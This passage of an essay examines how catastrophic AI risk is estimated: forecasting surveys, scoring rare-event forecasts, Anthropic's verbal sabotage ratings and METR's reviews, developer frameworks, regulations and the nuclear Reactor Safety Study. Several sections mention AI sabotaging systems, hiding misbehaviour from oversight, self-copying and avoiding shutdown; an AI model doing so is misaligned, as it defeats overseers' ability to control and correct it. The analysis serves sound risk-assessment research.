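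The chance that at least one of the 18 listed risks occurs can't be lower than 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. But the risks overlap. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are more like causes of other disasters than separate disasters. Someone who treated all 18 risks as independent would count many of the same deaths several times.

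The experts also estimated the risks assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. But all 24 stayed above 5%, and if 24 independent risks each had a 5% probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be 71%. An organisation that wants the overall probability should ask experts for it directly, or at least ask which risks would tend to occur together.

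### How the format changes the answer

The way a question asks for a probability can affect the answer as much as the way it describes the event. The XPT's organisers also surveyed members of the public about human extinction. The median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, with another. This gap shows that most of these people had no stable estimate to report. The versions differed both in their example probabilities and in whether people answered with a percentage or with odds, so the survey doesn't show which difference mattered.

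Even specialists who spend weeks on a question may be anchored, meaning that their answers are pulled towards a number they have just seen. The XPT's participants received a list of seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. One reader of the results suspected that the list had anchored the experts, whose median for extinction was fairly close at 3%. But the superforecasters had the same list and their median was 0.38%, so the list alone can't explain the experts' answer. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that a well-known estimate of 10% had instead kept answers down, because people treated it as the most pessimistic respectable view and were reluctant to go above it.

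In the Delphi study, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea what to expect might give each level 20 points, implying a 20% chance of catastrophe. This could help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for every risk, even with precautions and even for risks such as exposure to toxic content. Nobody has tested this explanation by asking similar experts the same questions in a different format.

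Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thinks the figures are still worth collecting, because people who argue about policy already assume that the risk is large or small and rarely state a starting point. That is a good reason to publish the figures, but not to treat 0.3% as accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. Future panels could randomly assign members to answer in odds or percentages and publish both results, so that readers can see how much the answer format affects the estimates.

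### Three centuries of quiet years

People can normally find out which of two forecasters is better by waiting. For rare catastrophes, the wait is far too long. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance at 1% and another at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 on the first view and 0.999 on the second, so it favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. It multiplies with each independent year, so the number of quiet years needed for a ratio of 20, which is fairly strong evidence, is

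ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 330

Someone who trusted both forecasters equally at the start would give the lower estimate only a 52% chance of being right after ten years without a catastrophe, and 66% after 75. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but the forecasts are meant to help prevent such an event.

Waiting for a single distant deadline is also unlikely to show which estimate is better. Suppose one person gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 250, but both people think that no catastrophe is the more likely outcome. If none happens, that result favours the second estimate by a factor of only 0.999/0.75, or about 1.33.

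The calculation with annual chances also assumes that the danger stays the same, but AI forecasters expect it to change. In AIRO's models, the chance of a catastrophe in the first 12 months was only 0.01%. For the cumulative risk to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the annual risk must average about 0.14% over the rest of that period. Their later figures imply about 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.14% a year after that. On these forecasts, 2027 would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, and we would learn almost nothing from that about the risk in the 2040s.

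Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score. If two forecasts put the annual chance of a disaster at 20% and 2%, 15 years without one would favor the lower forecast by a ratio of about 20. LEAP's forecast of an event with 50 deaths can therefore be partly tested within a working lifetime. But a forecaster could be right about crashes and cyberattacks and wrong about whether AI could kill hundreds of millions of people.

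### Predicting other people's forecasts

Since the XPT's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Those who predicted the others' answers most accurately scored highest. The hope is that people who understand a subject well enough to predict thoughtful colleagues' conclusions are also more likely to be right about it.

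There is some evidence that forecasters with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. If the same were true of long-range questions, the XPT's lower estimates would deserve more weight, because in both groups the people with better scores tended to be less worried. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

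Reciprocal scores are a reasonable way to find people who have understood the debate, but they are weak evidence about which side is right. Superforecasters beat the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If the right answer were 10% and every group said 1%, a participant who predicted 1% for each group would get a perfect score.

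### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how probable a catastrophe would be if something else happened first. LEAP's experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress by 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks:

| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | Slow progress | All scenarios together | Rapid progress |
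|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These answers let readers replace the part of a forecast they distrust. LEAP's figure of 2% by 2050 depends on how likely its experts think rapid progress is, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a reader who gave rapid progress a 60% chance would get 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%. The reader would still rely on the experts' estimates of 5% and 1%, which nobody can check.

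People can check whether the experts' answers are consistent with each other. On the same two-scenario assumption, the 2030 figures imply that the experts gave rapid progress by 2030 about a 24% chance, since 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is 0.3%. The 2050 figures imply a similar 25%, but the 2100 figures imply 38% for the same event. This modest mismatch may not mean that any expert was inconsistent, because each number is a separate median, and the medians of a group don't have to follow the rules that one person's probabilities do.

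In a survey after the XPT, the superforecasters who replied gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Their earlier median, without that assumption, was 0.225%. If one person gave both answers, they would imply at most a 22.5% chance of such AI by 2070, because a higher chance would push the overall probability of extinction above 0.225%. Some readers found it hard to believe that forecasters expected such slow progress. The two extinction questions were also worded slightly differently, so the gap could reflect inconsistent answers, expectations of slow progress or both.

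AIRO's conditional questions have much nearer deadlines. Its models forecast the highest score any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, six months later. Each model then estimates the risk assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this assumption raised the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. After six months, the institute can check whether the models' new estimates change in line with their conditional estimates. This is worth testing because people's estimates in the biorisk surveys did not seem to rise after AI matched the virologists. But the test would check only whether the models are consistent, not whether the factor of 1.42 is correct.

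### Early indicators

Researchers have also looked for events observable within a few years that would change people's estimates of the distant risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how each possible result would affect their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

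A good indicator has to be both surprising and reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 5.5%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.5%. The expected value of her future estimate is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%, the same as her current estimate. This is always true of consistent beliefs, since anyone who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now.

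Measured by squared error, as in the Brier score, the warning sign would still give her about 2.3% as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. McCaslin and colleagues rate their questions on a similar scale, where 100% is the most informative a question could be. Their most informative question, whether AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffective, scored 6.34%. The next, at 3.55%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. The best of the widely answered questions on forecasting sites scored only 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

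The comparison is useful for choosing what to monitor. Popular forecasting questions about AI's abilities and business success may reveal little about catastrophe. But the highest-scoring indicator is itself a disaster, so much of the harm would have happened by the time it appeared. The ratings also come from only eight people, who made difficult judgements quickly. Researchers can begin to check in 2030 whether these people change their minds as much as they predicted.

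### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to see whether careful argument would bring their views closer. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

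They forecast an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The medians hardly converged:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The ratio between the two estimates fell only from 250 to about 170. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why their estimates changed.

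Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The events they examined for the years up to 2030 didn't explain most of it either. One of the best indicators they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their estimates by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

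Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave that finding about a 1% chance. If it came, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the concerned group's estimate. The finding would also clearly support the concerned group's view of AI, and a refusal to update would be much harder to defend. If the finding didn't come, the sceptics would barely change their estimate, because they never expected it, while the concerned group would become less worried.

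The two groups differed more deeply over what they treated as the normal course of events. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the results pointed out that this may not reflect temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the past itself. Even so, long arguments about the future have often been wrong, and the concerned group's argument failed to persuade forecasters with good records.

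The study can't show how informed people in general would respond to such a debate, because the organisers chose participants for their opposing views. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts, so differences in training, social circle and forecasting skill can't be separated. The study does show that people can still hold estimates of 20% and 0.12% after dozens of hours of serious criticism. An organisation that adopted either figure would therefore mostly be choosing whose starting assumptions to trust.

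The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition, which includes outcomes much less extreme than extinction. The rest comes from the longer period, because the groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Rodriguez suggested to Karger that both groups might want many of the same precautions, although the sceptics would see less reason to hurry.

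## What AI developers and regulators use now

AI companies have to decide what to train and release while informed people still disagree about the risk by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports that build up a risk rating step by step, so outsiders can see which steps use numbers. The ratings and most of the steps are expressed in words.

### Anthropic's ratings since 2025

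The ratings discussed here concern the risk that an AI model with wide access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic first called this risk "sabotage" and now calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". (Roughly, a model is misaligned if a fully informed, reasonable person would object to what drives its behaviour.) *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, as practice for later obligations. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the company's current safety policy. It was updated in April, and the August edition (2026) set out the argument in much more detail.

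| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". In August, it raised the rating. Readers can't tell from these ratings which increase in risk was larger.

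The February report also uses "low" in two ways. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and rates three of them "very low", sometimes adding "but not negligible". It rates the fourth, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In these ratings, "low" is one step above "very low", but a few lines later Anthropic sums up all four risks as "low", which then includes "very low".

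Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test compares quantities, so Anthropic must have had at least a rough upper limit on the expected harm in mind. SaferAI makes the same argument about the word "sufficient", and it applies even more directly here.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), a news report on the August edition, presented the new rating as a rise in risk. Anthropic gave a slightly different explanation in a later document about its Mythos 5.1 model, attributing the change to "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. The argument in the August report supports a rating of "very low" for most of the risk, but Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it was less sure of the argument.

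That is sensible, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its argument is sound, and thinks the risk is 0.01% if it is and 2% if it isn't. Its overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. If some embarrassing incidents reduce its confidence in the argument to 80%, the estimate rises to about 0.41%, even though the risk if the argument is sound is still 0.01%. Anthropic told readers the direction of such a change and the reason for it, but not its size, so they can't tell whether it was a factor of four or forty.

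### How the August argument combines its terms

In the August report, risk means the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic should expect from misaligned behaviour after its precautions. The report divides most of this risk among three types of misalignment. The first is already known. The second is unknown and pervasive, so it would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. The third is unknown and context-dependent, so it would appear only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

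risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that precautions fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues for a grade for most of these terms:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No grade | Somewhat likely to prevent it |
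| Unknown and context-dependent | Graded together with harm | Low for the two combined | Likely to prevent it |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this breakdown an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can measure the terms.

Anthropic defines "pervasive", "known", "severe" and "unmitigated", which it uses to describe kinds of misalignment and harm. Mowshowitz goes through the definitions one by one and welcomes them, with reservations. None of the definitions he discusses gives a percentage for "unlikely" or an amount of harm for "low".

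The omission matters more in a product than in a single rating, because each multiplication enlarges the ambiguity. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent things to happen and an assessor calls each of them "unlikely":

| Meaning of "unlikely" | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |
| 6% (the bottom of Queensland's range) | 0.022%, or about 1 in 4,600 |
| 25% (the top of Queensland's range) | 1.6%, or 1 in 64 |
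| 30% | 2.7%, or about 1 in 37 |

A reader who takes the word to mean 30% gets a result 216 times as high as one who takes it to mean 5%, because their sixfold disagreement is multiplied over three steps. Even within Queensland's published range, results can differ 72-fold. Readings of 5% and 30% are plausible, since Sherman Kent's colleagues differed by more than that about a phrase they had all approved.

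Anthropic's own product is also ambiguous because its middle term is an amount of harm, not a probability. "Low" harm has to be low in some unit, such as deaths, dollars or an increase in the chance of a later disaster. Anthropic comes closest to giving a unit in a footnote to the February report, where it says it prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a relative 50% or more. If that likelihood were 2%, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%. A one-in-ten chance of such sabotage would then add 0.1 percentage points, and a one-in-a-thousand chance would add 0.001. The footnote gives a size for the harm, but the report describes its probability only with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "highly plausible".

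Readers can still check verbal ratings for consistency to some extent. Besides the three types in the table, Anthropic considers misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, and rates that risk "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating therefore could not have been "very low", whatever the other claims showed, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

### Claims that fail together

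Multiplying the probabilities of several claims also requires accounting for how the claims depend on each other. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its first one did. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence.

An invented calculation shows what this can do to a total. Say there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities:

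| | Without covert capabilities (90%) | With them (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misalignment exists | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Precautions fail to stop it | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Both | 0.2% | 16% | 1.78% |

Multiplying the two averages in the last column would give 3.8% × 17%, or about 0.65%, just over a third of the correct 1.78%. Almost all the risk comes from the unlikely case where both safeguards weaken at once. An assessor who writes "very unlikely" for the first row and "likely to be mitigated" for the second can record this only by adding an explanation, as Anthropic does.

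The same problem affects the evidence for individual grades. Anthropic grades unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and supports this with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave and an examination of how the current models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely". It is unclear whether these four grades together justify "very unlikely".

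The combined effect of the four arguments depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and each argument alone would lower this to 20% (for "unlikely") or 35% (for "somewhat unlikely"). If the four rest on entirely separate evidence, together they lower the probability to about 1.8%. If they all rest on the same evidence, three of them add nothing and the probability stays at 20%. The right figure is probably between these, since an ability to hide misbehaviour would weaken several of the arguments at once. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion on this point but isn't impressed by the particular arguments for it.

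This doesn't show that Anthropic's ratings are wrong. An analyst who wrote 5% in every cell could make the same mistake about dependence, as SaferAI's simulation does by treating the number of attackers and their success as unrelated. But a critic could change the 5%, recalculate, and show the company how much the mistake matters.

### What METR could and couldn't check

METR, the organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Its two reviews of the sections on automated research are the most informative about the role of labels. These sections cover a different danger, that AI could make research, including AI research, advance faster than society can cope with.

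In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". METR agreed, but because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It found the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen nothing else. METR mainly criticized a survey of how staff used the model, which had too few respondents, answers that were too coarse and questions framed in a way that biased the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in its argument it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

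METR's summary of that review doesn't object that "very low" is undefined, and the label evidently didn't prevent METR from assessing the report. It didn't in March either, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on sabotage generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places. Reviewers can examine a survey or a test without knowing what number the company would attach to its conclusion.

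The label "very low" makes the agreement between Anthropic and METR less informative. Anthropic might mean one in a million and METR one in a thousand, and the published reviews would read the same. An earlier attempt to explain the phrase also used only qualitative terms. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant that its models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe.

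In the review of the August report, by contrast, one of the questions involved a number. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for AI research, which the company associates with progress at twice the pace of work without AI. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covers.

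*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the review, gives the figures behind this disagreement. Anthropic's public report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

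METR is surely right about that. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would reduce this chance, though probably not to a level most people would describe as "not yet". A company using the safety buffer that Caputo and colleagues propose would have acted as if it had crossed the threshold well before its estimate reached 1.97.

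METR and Anthropic could therefore say precisely how they disagreed about the pace of research, but on catastrophic risk they could agree only on a qualitative description. However, the number did not settle the question. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological weapons in the same August report. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but he would prefer them to honour it even then.

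The amount of outside checking also varies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating of misalignment using only the company's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

### "Low" and "more than 10%"

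In September 2026, a month after Anthropic published the "low" rating, the head of its Alignment Science team, Evan Hubinger, gave the estimate that Harford cites, a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. He was backing a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios covered the dispute in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

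They are compatible, at least on paper. Hubinger himself called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online, a regional newspaper, reported, and said he was worried about what AI might become if it started to improve itself. He had also been an internal reviewer of the pilot report that rated sabotage risk "very low". The two assessments differ in almost every respect:

| | Anthropic's August rating | Hubinger's estimate |
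|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | Any AI, including systems nobody has built |
| Event | Misaligned actions that lead to catastrophic harm | AI kills all humans |
| Period | No stated number of years | Ten years |
| Probability | Low | More than 10% |

Hubinger's figure covers a wider range of AI systems and a longer period, which should make it the larger of the two. For him, these differences clearly outweigh the effect of estimating only extinction, which is a narrower event than catastrophe.

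Relating the two assessments requires knowing how fast the risk would have to grow. If "low" meant a 1% annual chance of extinction, the risk over ten years would be nearly 10%, even with no further progress in AI. If it meant one in 10,000, the annual risk would have to double every year for the total to reach about 10% over the decade, and more than half of that total would come from the final year. The word "low" fits Hubinger's estimate in both cases, but a government would face an emergency with present models in the first and have several years to improve safeguards in the second.

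Anthropic's report assesses present models, so it can't be used to answer the question. It discusses whether these models could make future ones misaligned, and some sections look ahead, but its rating covers risk only up to July. Mowshowitz would have liked an assessment of future risk from future models, though he accepts that the report is already long. Readers could relate current risk to future risk if they had an annual probability range for current models and a conditional estimate for more capable ones, like those the LEAP panel gave for slow and rapid progress. Both would be highly uncertain. Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and expressing it as a number doesn't make it better supported. All of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to it.

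### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers also use numbers for something other than likelihood. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The thresholds include a numerical criterion, under which a model can reach "Critical" for self-improvement by making a model generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't give a probability that would be sufficient.

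The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if its help to people with limited resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is a quantity, so this is closer to a risk threshold than a pure test of ability is, but the framework gives no figure for the probability or size of the harm. Jackson and colleagues' complaint about words such as "significant" also applies to "severe".

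Developers could defend this approach with the reasons Koessler and colleagues gave for relying on capability thresholds for now. But neither framework publishes the numerical risk threshold that they wanted capability thresholds to be based on.

### What the rules require

No major rule on AI risk obliges a developer or an ordinary organisation to publish a numerical probability of harm:

| Rule or standard | Who it is for | Must they assess likelihood? | Numerical probability |
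|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they sign | Yes | Allowed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | They must assess catastrophic risk | Unmentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, from 2027 | As in California | Unmentioned |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | Recommended | Allowed |
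| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that wants certification | Yes, where applicable | Unmentioned |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Any organisation, as guidance | Recommended | Allowed |

The EU Code, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, has the most extensive requirements. Signatories must model each systemic risk, starting from scenarios of how the harm could occur, and then estimate its probability and severity in words or numbers. They must also define tiers of risk that determine whether a model is acceptable. They must base these tiers on the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates.

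The Code could become stricter over time because it requires signatories to use methods that are at least "state of the art" for both modelling and estimation. If methods like SaferAI's become established, a regulator could argue that a qualitative label alone no longer meets this standard. Under the current text, a developer would have the better case, because the Code expressly lists qualitative scores as acceptable.

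California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition quantifies the harm but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

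Anthropic's ratings cover much more severe harms than the legal definition of "catastrophic" in California requires. The February report says that Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions like California's in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's law but far less severe than the harms Anthropic rates. This difference in severity can greatly affect the estimated probability. The LEAP experts thought a disaster meeting their lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion was about 30 times as likely by 2050 as the death of a tenth of humanity.

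SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may discourage developers from publishing numerical probabilities, because a published estimate of 0.1% could be compared with any figures staff used internally, while it would be hard to prove that "low" was false. The exception should protect an honest estimate, but a cautious company might still prefer to describe the risk in words.

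New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely. Both laws define the harm in terms of deaths and dollar damages and require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but neither requires a numerical probability.

Most organisations that use AI don't develop advanced models, so the documents relevant to them are general standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide, separate from the cybersecurity guidance described earlier. It recommends that organisations document the likelihood and size of each impact they identify, using quantitative methods, qualitative methods or a mixture. The framework doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, but it calls for organisations to set their own and to record any risks they can't measure.

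ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, lets organisations describe likelihood in ordinary words or mathematically. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that guidance to AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against the other two. To be certified, the organisation must assess the "realistic likelihood" of each risk where applicable, using a process that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated.

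The housing agency could meet that last requirement with its risk matrix, its 8% estimate or both, though an auditor might reasonably ask how two assessors working a year apart would both rate the same risk "unlikely".

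## Whether numbers improve an organisation's decisions

A forecast can become more accurate without changing what anyone does. Suppose a $60,000 filter would remove all risk of the housing agency's $3 million leak for a year. The filter is worth buying if the chance of a leak that year is above 2%. If the agency corrects its estimate from 8% to 12%, its Brier scores may improve, but it should buy the filter either way. A more accurate estimate improves the decision only if it might fall on the other side of 2% and the managers would then act on it.

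Researchers could test whether numbers improve decisions by randomly assigning similar organisations to keep risk registers with either probabilities or labels, then comparing their losses and safety spending some years later. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of whole organisations. The available evidence comes from the history of a few industries, forecasts inside companies and survey experiments.

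### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power has the longest record. In the 1950s and 1960s, US regulators asked engineers which accidents were "credible", such as a broken cooling pipe, and required reactors to withstand them. Early attempts to estimate probabilities went badly. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. At the lower probability, a reactor might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, decided not to publish the report for which the estimates were made. When a senator asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study.

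Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team drew event trees, which start with a fault and branch according to whether each safety system works. For each system they drew a fault tree, which starts with the system's failure and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. They could then use records of how often the parts failed to estimate how often a whole system would fail, even if no such system had ever failed.

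The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year, and gave its probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in either direction. With 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. Most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. The executive summary put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteor doing so in an American city.

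Critics attacked the figures, and the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the error ranges were "greatly understated". One reason was poor data, and another was common-cause failure, in which one mistake disables several safeguards at once. If two pumps each independently fail once in 100 attempts, they fail together once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance error that disables both, they fail together about once in 1,000.

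Lewis and colleagues also found errors that overstated the risk. The team had often chosen cautious values and had left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident. The reviewers thought the method was sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. Where data were too poor to support a probability, they recommended using the trees to find possible accidents and stating the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify".

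The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the criticism on 18 January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. According to a history on the commission's website, one official remembered "a chilling effect on the staff".

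### Three Mile Island

Sixty-nine days later, the pumps that supplied cooling water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The backup pumps couldn't help because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, and the operators thought it had closed because of a misleading indication on the control panel. As water escaped, they turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building kept almost all the radioactive material inside.

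Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought, and that the large pipe breaks that dominated safety work contributed less. The team had not foreseen the accident's exact sequence, and had studied reactors from other manufacturers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the regulator's priorities still didn't reflect the team's findings.

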